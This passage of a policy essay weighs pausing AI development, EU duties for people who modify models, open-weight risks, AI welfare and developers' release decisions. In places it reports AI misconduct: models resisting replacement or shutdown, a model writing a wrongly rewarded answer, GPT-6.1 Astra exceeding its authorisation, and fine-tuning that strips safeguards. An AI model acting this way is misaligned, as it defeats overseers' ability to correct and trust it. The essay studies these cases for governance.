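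Häggström also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of Bostrom could answer that waiting also harms people, and that a majority in good health might vote to delay a cure that a dying minority needs. That is a good reason to listen to the minority, but it doesn't give a few companies the right to decide for everyone.

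Bostrom says clearly that his analysis is partial and does not by itself support any policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions without taking responsibility for them. The complaint is partly fair, because Bostrom also offers a practical slogan that politicians could easily quote without the assumptions behind it. But the analysis is useful even to his opponents, because it shows that a long delay would do real harm to people alive today, and that anyone who wants one has to explain why it is justified despite that harm.

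### Counting people who might live later

On the impersonal view, the loss from delay is small compared with the loss from extinction. Suppose that humanity could survive for another million years, all equally good. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth 10,000 years, so a ten-year delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by just 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

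Delay is still risky on this view, because humanity could die out from another cause in the meantime. Bostrom cites Binder's simple 2021 model, in which waiting stops being worthwhile when these other dangers grow as fast as AI becomes safer. The table applies this idea and Bostrom's own formulas to a system whose initial risk of 20 per cent shrinks by a tenth each year.

| What the decision counts | Risk at launch | Best wait |
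|---|---|---|
| Living people, with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent | 19% | 8 months |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3 per cent | 15% | 2.6 years |
| Living people, with a death rate of 0.8 per cent and no discounting | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent from other causes | 1% | 29 years |

The impersonal view also has difficulties. About 620 million people die in ten years, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. It seems harsh to let them die to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, a change nobody could measure. A defender of the person-affecting view can add that people who never exist do not miss anything, so nobody has wronged them. Governments also spend far more on living citizens than on people who will live centuries from now.

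But few people are completely indifferent to what happens after they die. People would rightly criticize a government that stored nuclear waste in barrels designed to leak in 150 years, even though nobody now alive would suffer. One compromise is to give future people some weight without making the conclusion depend entirely on how many of them there might be, as Jones does when he adds a single future generation.

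Counting future people does not always favour caution. When Jones lowers his discount rate, so that the distant future counts for more, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with unlimited consumption and the middle row of his earlier table. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too.

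This result assumes that society must choose between AI now and AI never. If society could get the same longer lives a century later at a much lower risk, the low discount rate would again favour waiting, because future people would lose only a century of those gains rather than lose everything to extinction. Tom Houlden extended Jones's work to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). After correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause was best in some cases.

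### When a pause helps

A society that delays deploying a system can still deploy it later, but it can't undo a deployment that causes human extinction. The value of keeping that option open depends on what people learn or fix while they wait.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system has a flaw that would kill everyone, and that two years of study would reveal nine out of ten such flaws in time to fix them. Waiting would cut the risk to 1 per cent. About 1.6 per cent of people would die in those two years, and the system could not have saved all of them, so the delay would be justified even if only people alive today counted. If the study would reveal only one flaw in ten, it would cut the risk by one percentage point, and waiting might lead to more deaths than it prevented.

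This supports Bostrom's advice to pause late, when there is a real system to study. But his plan assumes researchers can keep the system under control while they study it. Growiec and Prettner argue that a sufficiently capable AI would resist being switched off or reprogrammed once it had taken over important decisions. If that could happen during internal use, a pause just before public release would come too late, and developers would have to stop at a weaker system they could still control.

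The effects of a pause depend on who pauses as well as when. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead time for extra precautions, because no government has to enforce the pause and it ends when a rival catches up. Such a pause can't last long, since the leaders are only months apart. A government can impose a longer one, but the work may move to other countries or into secret military programmes. An international ban could prevent some of that with inspections, but it would require a powerful enforcement system and increase the danger that a temporary ban becomes permanent.

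A pause can make the eventual launch more dangerous. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms while they are barred from training new models, their models can suddenly become much more capable when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom lists them without estimating how likely they are. Governments could reduce some of them. For example, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

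Amodei has also come to favour slowing down. Häggström read Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ends with the words "We have no time to lose," as a call to press ahead. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all the leading developers should slow down together to gain a year or two.

A pause of a year or two is far shorter than the impersonal view might require, but it is much easier to defend to people who care only about the living. At most about 0.8 per cent of living people would die because of each year's delay, even if AI would otherwise have prevented every death from the first day. For people who care only about the living, the pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. That is a modest reduction if the risk is 10 per cent. Someone who puts the whole risk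 at 0.1 per cent could not justify the pause this way, even if researchers used the time well. They would have to appeal to future generations or to other harms that a slower pace might prevent.

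## Modifying AI systems

Extra years of safety work protect people only if nobody later undoes that work. Companies and private users often modify AI models after release, and a modified model can be more dangerous than the one a regulator or developer judged acceptable. Modifying an AI system might also wrong the system itself if it is a moral patient, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake.

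### How changes add risk

The lightest changes to a model, such as giving it standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents, don't alter its weights. Fine-tuning alters the weights by training the model further on new examples. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank such changes by how far they go. They rank distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, as the most extensive.

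Fine-tuning can create unintended dangers. In one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios, a company fine-tunes a chatbot on human feedback that leaves out psychological warning signs, and the chatbot gives harmful advice in a sensitive conversation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change. A hospital that fine-tunes an approved model on its own records therefore can't rely on the developer's safety tests.

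Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the original model and the modifier to test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the original, an investigator can give both versions the same prompt. If only the modified version gives a harmful answer, the modification probably caused it.

### When the EU holds the modifier responsible

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), they do if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

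The Commission uses computation as an indicator of when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. This normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. One company uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model on medical texts. Another uses 10²⁰, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, to remove the model's refusals to help with weapons. Only the medical company becomes a provider by this measure, although the other company has made the more dangerous model.

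Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took. If they can't estimate it, they use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

For an ordinary model, the new provider only has to document what it changed, summarise the new training data and follow a copyright policy for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the duties are much heavier. The new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change those risks.

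The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the threshold may miss changes that need little computation but greatly alter a model's risk. Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, since the developer did not make it and chatbots are not normally high-risk under the Act. They propose combining a computation threshold with a check on whether the modification adds or increases a risk.

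The guidelines allow for a risk check, because a small modification could still count if it significantly changed the systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, mentions only the computation threshold, so a company that reads the FAQ may think a small modification brings no duties. A risk check would be less predictable for small companies, but a regulator could reduce this problem by listing a few changes that always count, such as removing a model's refusals to help with weapons.

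The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to use formal powers mainly when voluntary talks with a company are not enough. These measures will not stop a criminal who modifies a downloaded model in private.

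### Why nobody can control changes to published weights

A developer that keeps the weights can refuse a modification or reverse it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was withdrawn after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but copies still circulate widely.

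Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filters that the developer runs alongside it. Safeguards built into the weights take more work to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable such safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. A licence that forbids harmful uses helps little, because the developer can rarely enforce it.

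One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. The method may work less well for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Before publishing weights, a developer should therefore assess the most dangerous version that others could plausibly make from them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for malicious tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a similar principle in December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to test models intended for download with the protections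 of its online service switched off. Permission to offer a model online will not automatically include permission to publish its weights.

### What people gain from being able to modify a model

Supporters of open weights cite research, adaptation and local control. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. A start-up or school can adapt a model to its needs. A company with confidential data can run the model on its own computers, as Inc. Russia explains. EU law encourages this freedom by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets anyone modify them and they pose no systemic risk.

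There is little direct evidence of how large these benefits are. Özcan and colleagues infer their size partly from an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to countries' economic output in the long run. But ordinary software can't be retrained to help with a biological attack, so the estimate is weak evidence of the net benefit of publishing a powerful AI model.

Developers can provide some of the benefits of publishing a model's weights in less risky ways. They can give vetted researchers access to the weights, or let customers fine-tune the model through an API and inspect their training data, although researchers have also found ways around the safeguards on such APIs. Neither option gives users the independence of having their own copy, which they can keep using if the developer raises the price, withdraws the model or cuts off their country. This independence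 is a strong reason to publish a model that would remain fairly harmless after any modification, but a much weaker one if a cheap modification could turn the model into a weapon.

### Whether modification could wrong the system

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems may realistically become moral patients in the near future. They note that several scientific theories link consciousness to a certain way of processing information, such as making selected information available to the whole system at once. If one of these theories is right, a computer that works this way might have experiences and be able to suffer. They add that a system able to set goals, plan and reflect on its reasons might have interests that people can frustrate, even if it feels nothing.

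"Taking AI Welfare Seriously" asks companies to acknowledge the question of AI consciousness, assess their systems and prepare policies, though it does not claim that current systems are conscious. A mistake in either direction could do great harm. People might mistreat millions of copies of AI systems if they wrongly ignore the systems' interests, or sacrifice human welfare if they attribute interests to machines that feel nothing.

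Sceptics doubt that information processing is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with a living body's need to keep itself alive, which computers lack. A model's own statements are also poor evidence, since a system trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people will believe the illusion and campaign for the systems' rights.

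These objections are good reasons to think today's models are probably not moral patients, but nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule out the possibility. Developers therefore have a reason to take precautions that require little sacrifice, but hardly a reason to give up medicines or safety measures for an AI system's sake.

Anthropic has gone further than most developers by including a welfare assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, although it remains "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has experiences or interests that matter morally. Its staff interviewed the model about its circumstances, tested which tasks it preferred and measured internal patterns associated with emotions. A clinical psychiatrist and Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, made separate assessments. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed the most psychologically settled it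 had trained, though some concerns remained.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a case in which training may have caused a conflict. The company had accidentally rewarded a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The model repeatedly worked out the right answer, then wrote the wrong one in language that sounded distressed. If a model can suffer, faulty training is one way to cause that suffering, though this case does not show that the model felt anything.

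In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

### The Swiss rule applied to an AI system

Article 8 of the Swiss Gene Technology Act protects animals and plants from modifications that substantially harm their typical features, unless an overriding interest justifies the harm. The Act covers only living organisms, and neither Anthropic nor Long, Sebo and colleagues draw an analogy with this rule, so applying it to AI is a thought experiment.

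In Swiss law, dignity belongs to living beings, so the rule would first need a different reason to protect AI systems. That reason would have to be the possibility that they are moral patients.

An authority would then have to identify the system's characteristic properties. Sight is typical of hens because nearly all hens have it, whatever a breeder wants. An AI model has no such natural standard. Before its developer trains it to be an assistant, it can continue a text in almost any voice, and its later character comes from deliberate choices. If the authority treated the model family as its species, the developer could change what is typical with its next release. A better standard is the set of abilities and stable preferences that a particular model has just before the modification.

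Modifying an AI system could plausibly harm it by causing a state like distress, frustrating a stable preference or removing a protective ability. For example, some Claude models have been able to end persistently abusive conversations since August 2025. If these models have interests, removing that ability could harm them. A change that takes nothing from a model, such as teaching it Finnish, is not harmful merely because it alters the model.

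The authority would finally weigh the harm against the interests that the modification serves. Three invented modifications would get different answers:

| Modification | Possible harm to the system | Interest served | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse help with biological weapons | Slight, if any | Protecting many lives | Justified |
| Training a companion chatbot to be miserable when users leave | Serious, if it can feel misery | The company's revenue | Not justified |
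| Training a model never to report distress | Unclear, but real distress would go unnoticed | Fewer upset users | Hard to justify |

Robert Alexy's formula is one way to account for doubt about an AI system's moral status. If the claim that the system can suffer is only not evidently false, a serious harm (4) is multiplied by ¼, which gives it a weight of 1. A benefit that is certain outweighs this harm if it is moderate (2) and equals it if it is light (1). This calculation favors the AI system, since someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it can suffer would give the harm far less weight.

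### The comparison with animal experiments

Some AI experiments are more like experiments on animals than gene technology is. Safety researchers sometimes tell a model that its developer is about to replace it, to see whether it will resist. Long, Sebo and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow from the oversight of research on animals and humans.

The main obstacle is that nobody can measure the burden an experiment places on an AI system. The Zurich authorities could grade the distress of macaques because they knew how restraint and thirst affect primates. An expert asked to grade an AI experiment from 0 to 3 could not rule out a 0 or a 3. It is also unclear how to count subjects. The disputed Swiss study of the neocortex involved 36 macaques, while a developer could run a test on 36,000 copies of a model in a day, and those copies might count as 36,000 subjects or as one.

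A simple review could still be useful. Researchers who want to provoke apparent distress could write down what they hope to learn, then use the least capable model and the fewest runs that would answer the question. But unlike the Zurich researchers, Anthropic doesn't need a licence, and although it consults outsiders about welfare, it decides for itself what to do.

### Systems that welcome their use

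Training may create interests instead of harming existing ones. Before training, a model is a set of random numbers, and nobody exists who could have had a better life. The Swiss rule avoids this problem for animals because it compares a blind hen with other hens, and so applies even if the hen could never see. AI systems have no species for such a comparison, so one trained from the start to have a narrow or unpleasant existence might never count as harmed. A regulator would instead have to ask whether it is wrong to create such a being.

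A developer could also train a system to enjoy whatever people want from it. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe designed to be happy to fly into the sun for the sake of science. The probe suffers no distress and gets what it wants, but they think it would be wrong to give a being with human-like moral status so little regard for its own life. In their view, such a being should be able to appreciate its own worth and question the values its designers gave it.

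Steve Petersen, another philosopher, defends designing willing servants. He argues that people do not choose their basic desires either, and that a robot that loves doing laundry may be better off than a person who hates her job. His argument is convincing for harmless work that the robot could give up if its preferences changed, but much less so for the probe, because its designers gave it the desire that leads to its destruction.

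Designing AI systems to be content also makes assessments of their welfare harder to interpret. Anthropic trains Claude to have a particular character, so if Claude seems settled, it may be content or may only have learned to sound content. Measurements of its internal patterns help a little because they do not rely on what Claude says. But training may alter those patterns too, and nobody knows whether they involve any feeling.

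### When restraint conflicts with safety

Schwitzgebel and Garza's demand for freedom is hard to reconcile with safety. A powerful system that questions its designers' values might reject the value of not harming people. Retraining, close monitoring and shutdown are standard safety measures, but each would be serious if done to a person. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview took a few problematic actions, and that the company's current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems. A rule against changing a model's character would stop Anthropic from correcting such behaviour.

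If a developer has good evidence that a model is dangerous, people's safety should take priority over the speculative harm of modifying it. Even a person with full rights may be restrained from killing others. Modification is less clearly justified when it only makes a product more profitable. A developer can avoid the conflict between people's interests and the model's by not building systems whose moral status is seriously in doubt, but it would then give up their benefits.

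Some precautions serve both human safety and the possible interests of AI systems. In Anthropic's tests, some models behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company gives this as one reason for its promises to retired models. Securely storing the old weights also lets a developer retrain a dangerous model immediately and restore the earlier version if people later conclude that the change wronged it.

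## How AI developers weigh benefits when they decide on a release

The largest AI developers have published policies on severe risks, but these differ in how they account for benefits. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to apply theirs to models so capable that neither company wanted to give everyone full access.

### What company policies say about benefits

Meta addresses benefits most explicitly, in a section on assessing them in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 framework in April 2026. Meta argues that the good AI can do for society is the reason to develop it, so decisions about developing and deploying it should consider benefits as well as risks. It admits that benefits are hard to measure, and that even if a company can quantify a productivity gain, someone still has to judge how much that gain matters to society. Meta gives no method for comparing benefits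 with risks, and does not say at what level of risk benefits stop counting.

Other parts of the framework limit what benefits can justify. Meta rates a model as high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties. It may then deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Read literally, this means no benefit can justify deploying a model whose risk remains high. Benefits mainly affect the choice of safeguards, because Meta wants to reduce the risk without eliminating the model's benefits. This resembles HSE's approach, which sets a fixed limit on risk and allows some weighing below it.

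How strict the limit is depends on which safeguards Meta considers sufficient. In one illustrative example, a model has to respond safely to at least 80 per cent of the questions in a test of dangerous biology, and to at least 40 per cent when testers use typical tricks to get round its safeguards. Meta says it may demand more where the danger is greater. It may have chosen 40 per cent rather than 90 partly out of concern for legitimate biologists, without listing this anywhere as a benefit.

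The new version is also more permissive about dangerous models. In 2025, Meta's rules were to stop developing a model at the critical level and not to release a high-risk model. Meta may now continue development in the first case and release the model in the second if its safeguards are good enough. The new version is stricter in another respect, because a model can now count as high risk even if other models would also make a catastrophe possible.

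Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in every Risk Report whether it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. But a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's important models together and appears only every three to six months. If the company releases a much more capable model in between, it has to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but not of its benefits. Anthropic can therefore release a model without ever comparing that model's benefits with its risks.

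OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 focuses on risk. If a model could make severe harm substantially easier, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk before releasing it, but the company does not have to estimate the model's benefits. Google DeepMind mentioned benefits more directly when it published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It warned that strong protections could slow innovation and limit access to useful abilities, so developers had to find a balance.

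| Developer | Role of benefits in the policy | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Considered alongside risks, mainly in choosing safeguards | The Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Anthropic | A risk-benefit determination in each Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | No separate estimate required | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
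| Google DeepMind | A general aim of balancing protection with access | An internal governance body |

Under DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, permission to offer a model online does not include permission to publish its weights. Most people can get a model's ordinary benefits from the online service. If DeepSeek decides on publication separately, it can ask what publishing the weights would add, such as independence from the company, and whether that is worth a risk nobody can reverse.

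### Anthropic's case in February 2026

In its Risk Report for February 2026, the first under its new policy, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that they would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and rated the risk for new kinds of these weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, although METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the evidence for that rating.

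On the other side of the comparison, Anthropic counted only the benefits it brings beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. This is a sensible baseline, because if Anthropic closed, its customers could buy similar models from its rivals. It named three such benefits:

- **Especially useful applications.** Anthropic gives charities discounts of 70 to 75 per cent and builds tools for scientists. More than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature and similar sources in the previous 28 days.
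- **Safety practices that others can copy.** The company develops methods for testing models, preventing misuse and protecting weights, and makes them cheap enough for a competitive business to use.
- **Information for the public and governments.** It publishes what it learns about dangerous capabilities and advises legislators. It argues that people take this advice more seriously because Anthropic builds leading models itself.

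Anthropic's development and deployment of AI to date pass a cost-benefit test because the risks are low and staying at the frontier puts the company in a position to provide the benefits of advanced AI.

This argument can support Anthropic staying in business, but not any particular release. All three benefits come from its position as a leading company, which it would hardly lose by releasing one model three months later or with stronger filters.

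Anthropic also leaves out of its ratings the harm it may do by speeding up AI development at other companies, which copy its methods or train their own models on Claude's answers. It calls this effect inherently difficult to quantify and a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk. But without knowing how large this harm is, nobody can tell whether the benefits exceed it. The evidence shows at most that Anthropic's work passes the test if it speeds up the field only a little, or if doing so is not very harmful.

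### What changed by August

Anthropic expected its account of benefits to become more important if the risks rose, and it soon judged that they had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from very low to low. Mowshowitz explains that the new rating partly reflects greater uncertainty. Anthropic's individual arguments still supported a rating of very low, but the company was no longer confident enough in them to give that rating.

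The August list of benefits was longer. According to Mowshowitz, it included the restricted release of the model Claude Mythos Preview, a refusal to let customers use Claude for some kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for safety laws such as California's SB 53, work on the models' character and welfare, and strong safeguards. Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

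Some of these items are precautions against dangers that Anthropic creates. A filter that stops Claude from helping with a biological weapon is valuable, but the assessment already counts that value as lower residual risk. Counting it again as a benefit is like crediting a car maker twice for its brakes, once for making the car less dangerous and once for saving lives. A safeguard is a separate benefit only if it also protects people from other companies' models, for instance because those companies copy it.

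Anthropic could have made a rough comparison in money. Mowshowitz reports that it expects a new kind of biological weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. At the high end of its estimates, the chance that someone develops and uses one is 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Anthropic also notes that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as bad as Covid could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Suppose the figure is $200 billion. A 0.2 per cent chance of something ten times as bad then means, in billions of dollars a year:

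200 × 0.2 × 10 = 400

If Claude raised the probability of such an attack by a hundredth of its current level, it would add $4 billion a year in expected damage. At the low end of the estimates, 1 in 20,000 per decade, it would add only $10 million. Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low. Still, the calculation is useful for judging how large the benefits would have to be. A discount for charities might be worth more than $10 million a year, but probably not more than $4 billion.

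### Four release decisions

Decisions about individual models show more clearly what each developer hoped to gain and what it was prepared to give up.

Anthropic finished **Claude Mythos Preview** by April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes it as significantly more capable than any earlier Claude model, particularly at software engineering and computer security. Anthropic did not offer the model to the general public, but let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

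The benefit depended on restricting access, because if everyone had received the model at once, attackers could have searched for the same flaws as defenders. Giving defenders a head start preserved much of the model's value for security while reducing the danger. Under the necessity step of proportionality, a decision-maker should look for this kind of milder alternative.

The restriction did less to reduce dangers inside the company, where staff used the model heavily. Anthropic judged the risk that Mythos Preview would cause serious harm on its own initiative to be very low, but higher than for previous models. It had also found errors in its training, testing, monitoring and security. Anthropic did not consider these errors a significant danger with this model, but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable ones. Mowshowitz mentions that a few outside contractors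 got around the restriction and used the model without permission, although Anthropic checked the records and concluded that the risk was low.

Anthropic divided one model into Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards and is meant for general use, and Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

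Mowshowitz finds these two positions hard to reconcile. He thinks the tests showed considerable help with biology, and accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts while imposing "draconian" filters on everything biological. Anthropic's actions make more sense than its classification. If the evidence is unclear and a mistake could be catastrophic, a developer has good reason to add filters before it is sure it needs them. But if the company applies strict filters whether or not a model has reached the threshold, outsiders learn little from being told that the model hasn't reached it.

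These filters mainly burden a small group that includes people developing vaccines and medicines. They may be among those who could do the most good with the model, and they may wait days or weeks for an exemption.

In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI thereby took on the burden of proving that the model lacked such capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for computer security, the highest level in its framework. It then released Astra but restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

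This decision separated the model's abilities by subject. Someone who wants help with a contract or a spreadsheet doesn't need advanced hacking skills, so the restriction preserves most of the benefit. The restriction works less well for computer security, where requests from attackers and defenders look alike. A small software company outside the group of testers can't use the model's full abilities to check its own product.

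**GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI had planned to release a successor in October but shelved it. According to Reuters' summary of a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, this was because the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Checking users' identities does not solve this problem, because the model might interfere with unrelated systems even when a trustworthy hospital manager gives it a harmless task. OpenAI could have released a version that only answers questions and can't act on other computers, but this would have removed much of the value of a model meant to carry out long tasks. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, so withholding its successor denied them only the improvements over Astra. OpenAI had a strong case for waiting, since the extra benefit was modest and the extra risk was uncontrolled.

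| Decision | Main benefit | Main risk | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Repairing software before attackers find its flaws | Attacks on software, harmful actions by the model | Selected organisations only |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Wide general use | Help with biological weapons | One version with safeguards, one without |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wide general use | Attacks on software | Strongest cyber functions restricted |
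| GPT-6.1 Astra | Improvement over GPT-6 Astra | Actions beyond what users authorised | Withheld |

In all four cases, the developer made the decision itself, and the people whose hospitals, banks and power supplies depended on the result had no vote.

### How long a restricted release should last

Giving defenders access to an AI system before other people helps most at the start, when they can fix the worst flaws. The drawback grows the longer other people have to wait.

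Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If the developer releases it to everyone, each unrepaired flaw would cause an average of $2 million in damage. Five million legitimate users would each gain $50 a month from the model, so every month of restricted access costs them $250 million in total.

| Restricted period | Flaws repaired | Damage prevented | Benefit lost by other users | Net gain from restriction |
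|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 months | 700 | $1,400 million | $1,000 million | $400 million |
| 8 months | 800 | $1,600 million | $2,000 million | −$400 million |

Restricting access for four months is better than not restricting it, but eight months is worse. The developer should open access when defenders repair fewer than 125 flaws a month, because another month of restriction would then do more harm than good. If a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, defenders' head start ends early and the developer has less reason to keep excluding legitimate users.

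The example leaves out how the developer chooses the defenders. A large bank is more likely to be invited than a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies use. Users of the bank's software benefit from its repairs, but the volunteer's program may keep its flaws until the model's general release, when attackers can use the model to search for them too. A developer can reduce this problem by letting security firms use the model to test such programs for the volunteers. Meta's framework describes a similar approach. When a model passes its threshold for cyber capabilities, Meta plans to study whether the model helps attackers or defenders more, and to consider giving special access to defenders, including widely used open-source projects.

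Restricted access also gives developers power over their customers. A company that controls the best tool for finding software flaws can decide which firms and countries are best protected. It may use this power responsibly, but an excluded firm has nowhere to appeal. A regulator could require developers to publish their criteria for access and to let an outside body review refusals.

### Models that stay inside the company

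In the most restricted deployment, only the company's own staff can use a model. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased system called Model 2 heavily for programming, generating data and other tasks. Anthropic found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal purposes but had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

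Outsiders can misuse a model that is withheld from them only if they steal it. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic protects Model 2 well enough, because the company's security measures are not designed to stop the most capable states. The model could also make mistakes or take harmful actions inside the company, where it may help build its successors.

The direct benefits of keeping Model 2 in-house go almost entirely to Anthropic. The public gains if staff use it for safety research or to build better products, but also bears part of the risk if it mainly speeds up the race between developers. Axios quotes the concern that Anthropic could reach human-level AI first by continuing its work internally while others slow down. Keeping a model in-house therefore needs its own justification, and a regulator should not treat it as a way to avoid the question of deployment.

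Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. The rule covers risks but not benefits. Staff may also have used the model for some time before the company reaches that conclusion, so the public may learn about the danger only after being exposed to it.

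### Developers as judges in their own case

Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's cost-benefit conclusion with "They would think that." He sees merit in several of the benefits Anthropic lists but thinks the company can't be objective about them. Its executives and employees have money and reputations at stake, and many joined because they believed building AI at a careful company would do good. People with that belief may overestimate the benefits even if they don't care about money.

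The four release decisions are evidence against the most cynical version of this criticism. OpenAI gave up the revenue from a planned release, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most of its potential customers. Mowshowitz himself thinks both companies have made seemingly good decisions about what to release and when, but he no longer expects them to follow their written rules literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold even if it hasn't.

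Flexible judgement of this kind can lead to better decisions than a badly written rule, but outsiders must trust the people who exercise it, even when those people are eager to release a model.

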